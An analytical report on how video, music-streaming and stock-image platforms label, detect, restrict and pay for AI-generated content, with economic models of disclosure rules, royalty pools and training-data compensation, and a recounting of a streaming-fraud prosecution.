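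The low reversal rate is encouraging but doesn't measure the error rate. Someone who runs a hundred spam channels may not bother to appeal, and an innocent owner may give up after one refusal. Even an error rate of 1 percent would mean 1,300 wrongly terminated channels.

### Labels on YouTube

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI-generated or AI-altered video since 2024. Trivial changes such as beauty filters are exempt. At first most labels appeared in the expanded description, where few people are likely to look. YouTube reserved a more prominent label for sensitive subjects such as health, elections and finance, according to its post *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

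In May 2026 YouTube moved the label for photorealistic AI video directly below the player, and on Shorts it put the label over the video. It also began to detect such video automatically and label it if the creator hadn't. Creators can correct a label they think is wrong, but YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says the label is permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and on videos whose files contain a record, in a standard format called C2PA, that they are entirely AI-generated.

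These rules give creators some odd incentives. Creators who use Veo inside YouTube can never remove the label, but those who use another company's generator may avoid it if the file carries no record of its AI origin and YouTube's software misses it. Musicians who want to avoid the prominent label also have a reason to choose animation, because that label is only for photorealistic video, as Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* noted.

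YouTube says that a label alone does not affect how a video is recommended or whether it can earn money. But if viewers skip a video because of its label, the ranking software will presumably recommend it less, which can reduce the creator's income.

### TikTok's labels and its see-less control

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated video. It also reads C2PA records, and was the first video platform to do so, according to ChannelX (2026). In July 2026 it joined the C2PA steering committee. Editing or re-uploading a video can remove these records, so TikTok has added invisible watermarks to some AI-generated content.

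In November 2025 TikTok announced a test of a control that lets people choose to see more or less AI-generated video (TikTok, 2025). The control is in the "Manage topics" menu, beside settings for subjects such as dance and sports. It doesn't remove AI-generated video completely, and it depends on TikTok identifying AI-generated videos, so any that TikTok fails to label could still get through. TikTok also promotes its own AI tools, including Smart Split, which cuts long videos into short ones, and AI Outline, which helps plan videos.

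TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025 and over 3 billion by July 2026. Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos* compared the first figure with the more than 100 million items people upload each day and concluded that AI-generated videos were a small percentage of the total. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the 1.3 billion is a running total and the 100 million is a daily rate.

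The increase between the two totals gives a better estimate. TikTok labelled about 1.7 billion more videos in roughly eight months, or 7 million a day, which is about 7 percent of the 100 million uploaded daily. AI's true share of uploads is probably higher because some AI-generated videos go unlabelled, although TikTok may also have labelled older videos during those months. Kapwing judged that AI slop made up almost 60 percent of what TikTok showed to new accounts. Either TikTok fails to label many AI-generated videos, or it recommends them to new users far more often than their share of uploads would suggest, or both.

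TikTok also removes accounts, including 86 million fake ones in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tubefilter (2026), though fake accounts don't necessarily post AI-generated content. In July it said it would test better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine. YouTube's rule on AI personas covers much the same subjects but removes only the right to earn money. Tubefilter concluded that the flood of slop on TikTok wasn't subsiding despite the labels.

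### When would a creator admit to using AI?

The model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* also covers rules like these. Each creator makes one video, with or without AI, and its revenue equals the quality viewers perceive. The example below uses parameter values from the paper where it provides them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of an AI-generated video (a human-made one has quality 1) | 1 |
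| c | Cost of making a video without AI | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost with AI, as a fraction of c | 0.5 |
| r | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| β | Chance that the platform's detector classifies a video correctly | 0.6 |
| f | Fraction of its value that an AI-generated video keeps once labelled | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 |
| k | Further fraction it keeps if the creator hid the AI use and was caught | 0.8 |
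| p | Penalty for being caught | Chosen by the platform |

The value of f differs between creators. It might be near 1 for someone who makes abstract animations, whose viewers don't mind AI, and near 0 for someone who films their own travels. Under a rule that requires disclosure, a creator has three options, with these expected profits:

- Make the video without AI: 1 − r − c
- Use AI and disclose it: (1 − r)fv − δc
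- Use AI and hide it: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

In the last expression, the platform catches the creator with probability β, and the video loses value both because it is AI-generated and because the creator hid this. With probability 1 − β, nobody notices and the video earns its full value.

Disclosing is better than hiding when

f ≥ [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

and better than working without AI when

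f ≥ [1 − r − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)v]

With the example's numbers and no penalty, the first threshold is 0.77 and the second is 0.64. Creators with f between about 0.51 and 0.77 use AI and hide it. A penalty of 0.11, about a tenth of the revenue from a human-made video, lowers the first threshold to 0.64, equal to the second. No creator then gains by hiding AI use, and all who still use AI disclose it.

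If instead the only consequence of being caught is the label the creator should have added, then p is 0 and k is 1. The first threshold rises to 1, and hiding is at least as profitable as disclosing for every creator. YouTube's automatic labels come close to this case for a creator with no reputation to lose, although YouTube can withhold payment from channels that mislead viewers.

### When does the platform gain from requiring disclosure?

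In the model, the platform can instead label any AI-generated video its detector finds, without asking creators to disclose anything. A creator then uses AI if f is at least 0.40. The table compares this with a disclosure rule and a penalty of 0.11.

| Creators | Without the rule | With the rule | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| f below 0.40 (40%) | Human-made | Human-made | 0 |
| f from 0.40 to 0.64 (24%) | AI, labelled 60% of the time | Human-made | +0.068 |
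| f above 0.64 (36%) | AI, labelled 60% of the time | AI, always labelled | −0.026 |

Total revenue rises from 0.894 to 0.936, and the platform's 30 percent rises from 0.268 to 0.281, a gain of almost 5 percent. The creators' combined profit falls by 11 percent.

The platform gains from the rule because creators save money by using AI and the platform doesn't. Without the rule, an AI-generated video from a creator with f of 0.5 brings in 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for a human-made video. She loses 0.21 after commission but saves 0.25 in production costs, so she uses AI. The platform loses 0.09 in commission and saves nothing. The rule makes AI less attractive, so she goes back to making videos without it.

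If AI improves enough, the rule lowers the platform's profit. At an AI quality (v) of 1.5, the platform's best penalty still leads 32 percent of creators to work without AI, compared with 5 percent if there were no rule. Viewers lose some very good AI-generated videos, and profit falls from 0.320 to 0.315. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule raises profit when v is between about 0.64 and 1.36. The paper concludes that a platform also prefers to have no rule when AI quality is low, but by its own equations nobody in this example uses AI when v is below 0.64, so the rule makes no difference.

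Better detection also makes the rule less valuable. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, the platform's gain from the rule falls from almost 5 percent to less than 1 percent, because the platform already labels most AI-generated videos without it. By this reasoning, YouTube will depend less on creators' honesty as its automatic detection improves.

These results depend on several assumptions. Each creator makes exactly one video, so the model leaves out the mass uploading that worries platforms most. Viewers take any unlabelled video at face value, even if they know the detector misses 40 percent of AI-generated ones. Creators whom the detector wrongly accuses can clear themselves at no cost, which doesn't fit the complaints of faceless creators. The model also has no advertisers who might leave. Including them would probably strengthen the case for restricting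 poor AI-generated video, though a platform could restrict it through payment rules without labels.

### Do labels change what people watch?

The model also assumes that labels make viewers value a video less. Experiments outside video feeds partly support this. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as skilled salespeople when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but telling them so at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 percent.

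*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* cites later experiments with more varied results. Wang, Jung and Bapna (2025) studied virtual influencers, artificial characters who post as people do, and found that disclosing the use of AI caused negative feelings. Brüns and Meißner (2024) found that people saw a brand as less authentic when they learned that it used generative AI for its posts, particularly if AI had replaced human work entirely. Presenting the AI as an assistant weakened this reaction. But in a study of voice cloning, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2024) found that disclosure did not always reduce trust.

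The sales-call experiment is a poor guide to how labels affect a video feed. A customer on a sales call is being asked to spend money and has reason to wonder who is calling, while someone watching a ten-second cat video risks nothing and may not notice the label. The loss of value in a feed could therefore be much smaller than in the experiment, and it probably varies by subject, with medical advice losing more than cartoons.

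YouTube could measure how the new label affects viewing by hiding it from a random group of viewers. Comparing viewing before and after May 2026 would be less reliable, because YouTube introduced automatic detection at the same time and so changed which videos had labels.

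## Deezer and Spotify: AI songs and a shared royalty pool

Music services had been dealing with AI-generated songs for almost two years when YouTube decided to stop paying subscription money for them. AI's shares of supply and consumption are easiest to compare in music streaming, because the French service Deezer publishes both. On peak days, more than half of the new tracks Deezer receives are AI-generated, but AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of its streams.

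### Ninety thousand songs a day

Deezer has run its own detection software on new music since January 2025. The AI share of uploads rose from roughly 10 percent that month to 18 percent by April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The later figures in the table come from company releases in September 2025, November 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, and from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

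| Date | AI tracks per day | AI share of new tracks | Other new tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | Over 28% | About 77,000 |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | Over 34% | About 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

The number of non-AI tracks has hardly changed since November 2025, so AI songs have not visibly reduced how much music people release. The Next Web wrote that AI songs made up more than half of all June uploads, but Deezer claims this only for peak days in its notes to editors. If non-AI tracks stayed at about 95,000 a day, 90,000 AI tracks would be 49 percent of the total.

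Growth may have paused since then. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer release from October, again gives a figure of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. It also reports that Deezer detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the daily figures. Deezer had counted 13.4 million in 2025, leaving more than 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, but even 90,000 a day for all eight months would make only 22 million. The total may also include AI tracks that Deezer found among songs already in its catalogue.

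Since January 2026, Deezer has put AI music at 1 to 3 percent of streams. That range is too wide to show a trend, because the share could have doubled within it. Deezer judged that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalogue. The fraud typically involves software playing songs to collect royalties.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI music people play. If AI tracks get 3 of every 100 streams and 85 percent of those are fraudulent, 0.45 legitimate streams remain. Eight of the 100 streams are fraudulent in total, so 92 earn royalties, and AI tracks account for 0.49 percent of those. If AI tracks get 1 percent of all streams instead, their share is 0.16 percent. The true share could be higher, because 85 percent is a maximum and Deezer doesn't catch every bot.

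By the same calculation, AI tracks received between a tenth and a third of Deezer's fraudulent streams. The rest went to other music, which fraudsters were already profiting from without AI.

### What the detector hears

Generative models leave small artifacts in the audio they produce. People usually can't hear them, but software can detect them, and they are rare in recorded music. These artifacts differ between models, so Deezer can often tell which one made a song. The company names Suno and Udio, the best-known services that turn a written description into a finished song.

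Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At current volumes, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than 10 false alarms a day. These are the company's own figures, and it has sold the technology to others since January 2026. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI songs in its charts.

The error rates are probably most reliable for generators that Deezer has studied. Deezer says it can extend detection to almost any other tool if it has examples of the output, and that it has made progress on detecting AI music without such examples, but it gives no separate error rate for unfamiliar models. It also counts only fully AI-generated tracks. If a singer records a melody and lyrics that a chatbot wrote, the recording may contain no detectable artifact, because a person made the sound.

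Listeners are worse than the software at identifying AI songs. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in 2025, 97 percent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, guessing at random on each song would give a pass rate of 12.5 percent. The actual rate of 3 percent is well below that, which suggests that the chosen songs misled people.

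### Low listening is partly Deezer's choice

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it says these measures keep their share of listening low. The 1 to 3 percent share therefore doesn't measure how much people would play AI songs on a service that recommended them freely.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

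The 57 percent figure could reflect only a small amount of AI music. If each newcomer brought 500 tracks and AI songs were scattered among them at random, an AI share of 0.17 percent would be enough for 57 percent of people to have at least one. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 tracks would wrongly flag about 5 percent of libraries of that size. The finding shows that many people have come across AI songs without realising it, but it is weak evidence of how often they play them.

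### Dividing the pool

Most music services don't set a price for each play. They put a portion of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to streams. If the pool is P and a group of tracks has a share x of all the streams that count, the group receives

xP

If the royalty pool is $100 million and AI tracks get 0.5 percent of streams, they receive $500,000 and everyone else shares $99.5 million. The number of uploads doesn't affect the split. A million songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool, though the service still has to store and check them. AI tracks can therefore make up half of all uploads while reducing human musicians' royalties by only half a percent.

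Real contracts are more complicated, with separate pools for different countries and subscriptions, but the same reasoning applies within each pool. The table shows how the money would move if the AI share were larger.

| Situation | AI share of paid streams | AI tracks receive | Left for other music |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $99.5 million |
| AI gets 3% of streams and nobody removes any fraud | 3% | $3 million | $97 million |
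| Listening grows to a tenth | 10% | $10 million | $90 million |
| Listening grows to a quarter | 25% | $25 million | $75 million |

In the second row, AI tracks account for 3 percent of streams. Deezer's fraud filtering reduces payments to them from about $3 million to $0.5 million for each $100 million in the pool, and the difference goes to musicians.

Artists may not share the loss equally. Suppose the $100 million pays for 20 billion streams, or half a cent each, and a pianist has a million of them. She earns $5,000. Without the 100 million AI streams she would have earned $5,025, so dilution costs her $25. But if people who play her music while studying switch to AI piano pieces a tenth of the time, she loses about $500 more. A pop star may lose almost nothing, since listeners who want that singer are unlikely to accept a substitute.

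Deezer also cites a much more alarming forecast from CISAC, an international confederation of royalty collection societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. They estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. For AI songs to cause a loss that large just by taking a share of the royalty pool, they would need about 50 times the share of paid streams that Deezer's figures imply for 2026. That is possible if services start to recommend AI songs, but uploads alone won't cause it.

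Deezer announced stricter measures in July 2026. It will remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage but doesn't change anyone's royalties. By the end of the year, users will also be able to exclude AI music from their search results. Deezer still pays for genuine streams of AI tracks and says any decision to stop needs "careful consideration".

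### Michael Smith's imaginary audience

A shared royalty pool is an attractive target for fraud because one account can take out far more than it pays in. If a bot with an $11 monthly subscription plays two-minute songs around the clock, its 21,600 plays a month would earn $108 at half a cent each. If a service divided each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber played, a bot's owner could never recover more than the price of the subscription.

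Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme from 2017 to 2024. He bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator and uploaded them to services including Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music, according to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He used as many as 10,000 bot accounts to stream them.

Scripps News reported a calculation from the indictment in which 661,440 streams a day would bring in $1,207,128 a year, which works out at half a cent a stream. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reported that the bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. That is about four times the earlier rate, and at half a cent each, those streams would have earned about $400,000.

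Smith needed so many songs to avoid detection. A single unknown track with 80 million plays a month would attract attention, but spread evenly over 200,000 tracks, the same plays come to about 400 each. The songs didn't have to be good because no one was meant to hear them, so the scheme could begin years before AI music became convincing. The law firm Venable (2026) identifies this change of scale as the central risk of AI music for legitimate creators.

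Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on October 6 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls this the department's first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud. When prosecutors charged Smith, they accused him of taking more than $10 million, but *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026) gives the final figure as over $8 million. That money came out of other musicians' shares of the royalty pools. Smith must also forfeit millions of dollars and spend two years under supervision after his release.

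### Spotify judges the artist more than the song

Spotify, which is much larger than Deezer, allows AI music and pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of it, according to Houghton (2026) in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. Spotify targets spam, fraud and artists who don't exist.

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks, as Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge* noted. In October 2026, many news reports said that Spotify had removed 75 million songs, and Paul (2026) put AI in the headline, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*. The October statement gave no period for the removals, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), so the figure may well be the 2025 total. It also includes duplicates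 and very short tracks that people could have made without AI.

Spotify excluded 50 million tracks from recommendations in 2026. Most of them are probably still on the service, where anyone can search for them. Spotify identifies the tracks to exclude by combining what listeners skip or complain about with upload patterns, track information and the results of several companies' AI detectors. It says the tracks people skipped or ignored were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam, but it hasn't published the numbers.

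That method won't catch an AI song that people enjoy. The Velvet Sundown, an invented band with AI-generated publicity photos, gained a large audience in 2025, according to Fortune's *spotify asks creators to label songs when theyre ai generated* (2026). Another artist, Sienna Rose, released ten albums between September and December 2025 and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before listeners began to ask whether she was real.

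In September 2026 Spotify began to put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles that present a photorealistic AI-generated person. Artists can declare themselves, and Spotify's reviewers add the badge to profiles that seem to qualify, starting with those with large audiences. Spotify doesn't recommend badged artists unless a listener has shown an interest, for example by following one. PPC Land's *spotify drops ai persona artists from recommendations in mid september* attributed artists' loss of income to the lost recommendations. Artists can appeal, but Spotify hasn't published the criteria.

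The badge concerns who the artist claims to be, not how they made the music. Someone who generates every song with AI but uses a drawing of a mountain as a profile picture may not get the badge. For the music itself, Spotify relies on AI Credits, in which artists report how they used AI. As with YouTube's disclosure rules, people who want to hide their use of AI have little reason to report it.

Tidal, a smaller rival, identifies tracks that are almost completely AI-generated and pays no royalties for them. Other musicians benefit if that money stays in the royalty pool, but not if Tidal's contracts let it keep the money. If AI tracks have 0.5 percent of streams and Tidal excludes them when dividing the pool, everyone else's payment per stream rises by about 0.5 percent.

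### Would a service profit from cheaper songs?

Critics of streaming suspect that services would rather fill playlists with cheap music than pay record companies. In *Mood Machine* (2025), the music journalist Liz Pelly argued that Spotify did this before AI songs were common. According to Pelly, its playlists for studying or sleeping were filled with music that production companies supplied on better terms for Spotify. AI could supply the same kind of background music for even less.

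An AI track on standard terms saves a streaming service nothing, because a service that has promised to pay out $100 million pays that amount whichever songs people play. The service saves money only if the track's owner accepts a discount and the service can keep the difference. Its gain is the discount multiplied by the discounted tracks' share of streams and the size of the pool. For a $100 million pool, a 30 percent discount on 0.5 percent of streams is worth $150,000. On 20 percent of streams it would be worth $6 million, and if the service owned those songs outright, it could keep $20 million. The more listening a service can move to its own or discounted music, the stronger its motive to pay creators less.

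Spotify denied in 2017 that it had ever created fake artists and said it paid royalties on every track. Its current rules also count against the suspicion that it wants to move listeners to cheap AI songs, because they exclude AI Personas from its recommendations. They aren't evidence against Pelly's complaint, which was largely about human musicians recording under invented names.

Record companies also limit what Spotify can do. Spotify would lose subscribers without the most popular artists, so the record companies that own their music can resist any plan that shrinks their share of the royalty pool. This dependence on licensed work makes Spotify more like Netflix than Instagram.

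### Keeping generated songs inside a licensed service

The record companies have tried to control AI music themselves. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two announced a subscription service for 2026 that would use licensed music. Warner agreed to partnerships with both Udio and Suno the following month.

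These agreements also limit competition for royalties. When Udio settled with Universal, it stopped letting users download their songs and planned to keep new ones inside its own service. Suno said that free users would lose downloads and that paying users would have a monthly limit. Songs kept inside Udio can't earn royalties on Spotify, so the record company is paid for the use of its catalogue without having to share the royalty pool with them.

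The arrangement makes sense for the companies, but its value to individual musicians depends on how the fees are divided, and the companies didn't publish the financial terms. It also works only if people can't easily get the same result elsewhere. Deezer was receiving over 50,000 AI tracks a day in November 2025 and nearly 90,000 in October 2026, so the agreements had not stopped the uploads by then. DistroKid is a company that delivers musicians' tracks to streaming services. According to a headline on Houghton's site, Hypebot, Universal and Sony were also suing it that October to find out how much Suno music it handled.

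Spotify has a similar strategy. Hypebot reported that artists who release music through Believe and TuneCore, two other distributors, could opt into an AI remix tool on Spotify. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) called the company's record "uneven" because it was removing AI songs from recommendations while expanding its own AI products. The two policies are commercially consistent, because an anonymous AI track takes a share of the royalty pool and may annoy listeners, while a remix made on Spotify uses a song whose artist has agreed to it and gives the fan who makes it a reason to stay on the service.

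## Image marketplaces: admitting AI pictures and paying creators

Stock-image marketplaces sell businesses, bloggers and journalists the right to use pictures that photographers and illustrators upload. Like music services, they pay contributors part of what customers spend, but their customers seldom care who made a picture. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car for an article on petrol prices can use an AI-generated one.

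Image marketplaces differ on whether to accept AI-generated pictures. Adobe Stock sells those that contributors upload. A photographer named Kneschke counted almost half of its images as AI-generated, a percentage Adobe disputes, and calculated that it had accepted over 29 million AI images a month in early 2025 (PetaPixel, *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*, 2025). iStock promises customers a library made only by humans, but Juniper (2026) pointed out in *“Always AI-free” says iStock* that it encourages them to alter the pictures with AI.

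### A comparison inside one marketplace

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam study one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, without naming it. Buyers pay a monthly subscription, every image costs the same, and contributors receive 33 percent of the net price. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors must label these images. Anyone who hides their use of AI can lose their account and everything in it.

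Because of copyright concerns, the marketplace does not let contributors sell AI-generated images of real brands such as Starbucks or Gucci. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 395 branded search terms with about 1,450 ordinary ones, such as "tennis ball". They measured how uploads and sales changed for the ordinary terms and subtracted the change for the branded ones, a method called difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a general fall in demand.

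| Change relative to branded terms | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Active contributors | +89% | +47% |
| Active contributors of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Human-made images sold | −32% | −28% |

The newer figures come from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026), the abstract of a talk on the same marketplace. The older figures are the 2025 paper's regression coefficients, converted from logarithms to percentages. That paper's introduction gives smaller increases of 78 percent for images and 39 percent for sales, apparently because it reports the coefficients as percentages without converting them.

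The table probably exaggerates how much of the marketplace AI took over. If new images more than doubled while human-made ones fell by a fifth, AI would account for over 60 percent of new images, but Goldberg and Lam report only 36 percent. One likely reason is that they weight every search term equally, and AI-generated images increased fastest under search terms with few pictures.

Buyers on the marketplace bought AI-generated images, whereas AI songs get few streams on Deezer. The marketplace included AI images in its ordinary search results and let buyers filter them, while Deezer doesn't recommend AI songs.

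Human-made images became harder to sell. In the 2025 version of the study, the share of new human-made images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, almost a quarter of the earlier rate of about 24 percent for new images under ordinary search terms. Uploads of human-made images had already fallen by about 14 percent in the six months after the announcement, so some contributors seem to have left before the competition arrived.

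The effect on individual contributors is less clear. In the 2025 figures, sales grew more slowly than the number of contributors, so the average contributor sold fewer images, but in the 2026 figures sales grew faster than the number of contributors. A photographer who switched entirely to AI also counts as a lost contributor of human-made images, even if she earns as much as before.

The comparison with branded images could also exaggerate the decline. Buyers purchased 82 percent of new branded images, so photographers facing AI competition had good reason to photograph brands instead. That would raise the number of branded images and make the fall in ordinary ones look larger. Goldberg and Lam chose the comparison group differently to reduce this problem and got broadly similar results.

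### More pictures, but how much more variety?

To measure variety, Goldberg and Lam used software to turn each image into a list of 1,046 numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They measured how far each new image was from the average of the older images for the same search term. After AI arrived, new images were further from that average. The spread of distances grew by about 6 percent according to their results table, but they give the increase in variety as 28 to 35 percent in their introduction. The spread among human-made images fell slightly.

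Goldberg's newer abstract is less favourable to AI. It reports that AI-generated images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers. Human contributors moved into niches. Both versions can be right, because AI images can differ from older photographs and still closely resemble one another, as a thousand pictures of a robot shaking hands with a businessman would.

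Uploads of human-made images fell less for search terms mainly about people (about 17 percent) than for other terms (23 percent), even though total uploads grew faster for the terms about people. Sellers need a signed release for any recognisable person. A photographer can get one from her model, but someone who generates a face may not know whom it resembles. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement helps human and AI-generated work coexist.

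### Two art platforms with different results

Illustrators also reduced their output on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines the period after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. A month later, about 22 percent of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics. The share was lower for comics because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists.

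Among creators who didn't use AI, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3 percent for people who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial sites, and it was especially large for the most productive 1 percent. Each illustration also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matter because artists turn viewers' attention into paid subscriptions and commissions. Uploads and bookmarks fell more for franchises where AI-generated pictures were most common, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators started drawing characters from more franchises and avoided the tags that AI users favoured.

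Fewer than 0.5 percent of Pixiv's existing creators adopted AI. If the same was true of the stock-image marketplace, most of the human contributors it lost stopped uploading rather than switching to AI. However, stock photographers may be quicker to adopt AI because it saves them from hiring people to pose.

Lower prices can expand a market enough to raise its revenue. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, found that on a Chinese platform for commissioned art, average prices fell by 64 percent while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. If the average price per order had fallen by 64 percent, revenue would have dropped by 20 percent despite the extra orders. The fall in price per order must have been closer to 29 percent, perhaps because the 64 percent figure doesn't weight prices by the number of orders.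 Stock-image marketplaces charge one price for all images, so AI can't make individual pictures cheaper there in the same way.

### More sales without more revenue

On a subscription marketplace, more downloads don't necessarily mean more money, because a subscriber who downloads eight pictures a month instead of five may pay the same fee. Goldberg and Lam had no revenue data, and recent company results are poor. Shutterstock's content revenue fell by 12 percent to $178.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because the company had trouble attracting new customers. According to MarketBeat, Adobe told investors in March 2026 that its separate stock business, worth about $450 million, was shrinking faster than it had expected.

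Some customers now make pictures themselves. Goldberg and Lam thought this would matter little, because buyers pay marketplaces for reliable sourcing and clear rights. But in *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a customer reported cancelling a free trial because anyone who wanted AI images could create them "without paying Adobe Stock $30 per month". Another user recommended the filter that excludes AI images and put their share at about 48 percent. This is only one customer's complaint, but it points to a real risk in filling a marketplace with pictures that customers could generate themselves.

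Adobe has some protection because it also owns an image generator, Firefly, whose recurring revenue had passed $250 million a year. In April 2026 Adobe added AI editing to its image marketplace, so customers can now find an almost suitable picture and change it there, as Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* explains. This is a form of capture, since customers who would have left to use another company's generator stay with Adobe.

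### What contributors receive for training data

Firefly and similar generators need pictures to learn from, and contributors can respond badly when a company uses theirs. In 2020 Unsplash, a free photo site, released 25,000 images for training commercial AI, including work by some of its photographers. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of the release. Photographers uploaded less when their pictures were used this way, according to Kim and colleagues' summary of the result. Unsplash's contributors weren't selling their photographs, so the result may not apply to people who earn royalties.

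Adobe pays contributors an annual bonus and made its fourth payment on September 17, 2026. The amount depends on which pictures and videos Adobe considered for training over a year and how many licences those items sold. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion and doesn't let contributors opt out of training. It also lowered the minimum withdrawal balance from $25 to $1 for three months, so it evidently expected some bonuses to be very small. AI-generated pictures also count towards the bonus, so some of the money may go to people who made their pictures with Firefly.

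Shutterstock sells collections of pictures and videos to companies that train AI. Through a fund, it pays contributors an average of 20 percent of the revenue, divided according to how much of their material each collection contains. Contributors have been able to opt out since January 2023. Shutterstock also pays into the fund from sales of images that customers generate on its site.

The payments have been small. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported Kneschke's estimate that the median early payment was $0.0069 per image, which would give a photographer with 5,000 images about $35. He multiplied the median by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total of $4.24 million. The true total could be quite different if a few contributors earned much more than the median.

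Shutterstock's revenue from data, distribution and services was $21.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, down 47 percent from a year earlier, though this revenue varies with the timing of deliveries. Even if all of it came from training data, contributors' 20 percent share would be $4.2 million, or less than a cent for each of the 615 million images.

Getty Images pays contributors a continuing percentage of what its generator earns instead of a one-time fee, a company representative told AIwire (2025). These payments can grow with the product, but they are divided among many images. Getty trained a later version of the generator on 479 million images from its own library and other suppliers. If $1 million for contributors were divided equally among them, each image would earn about a fifth of a cent. Getty also protects its generator from competition. Its 2026 agreement with OpenAI lets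 OpenAI display Getty's pictures but not train on them, according to Apollo's *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*.

### Why creators might share work with an AI that competes with them

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, asked how much a platform should pay when creators can refuse to let its AI use their work. Each creator i chooses a quality x<sub>i</sub> and the fraction s<sub>i</sub> of her work to share with the AI. The AI's quality is

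Q = e × (s<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …)

where e measures how effectively it uses the shared work. Let X be the total quality of human work. The number of visits, T, grows with X. Human work gets X/(X + Q) of visitors' attention and the AI gets the rest. The platform pays creators a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue, in proportion to what each has shared. If each visit earns one unit of revenue, a creator's payoff simplifies to

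T × x<sub>i</sub>(1 + eρs<sub>i</sub>) / (X + Q) − c<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)

where c<sub>i</sub> is her cost of producing that quality. Sharing earns her a payment, which raises the numerator, but it also improves the AI, which raises Q and takes attention from everyone's human-made work. For a given level of quality, sharing is worthwhile if

ρ > x<sub>i</sub> / (X + Q′)

where Q′ is the AI's quality without her work. The right-hand side is roughly the fraction of the platform's total quality that she contributes. A star with a large share of the audience has a lot to lose from a better AI and will hold out for a high ρ, while a minor contributor will accept a low one. Sharing only part of her work is never better than both of the extremes.

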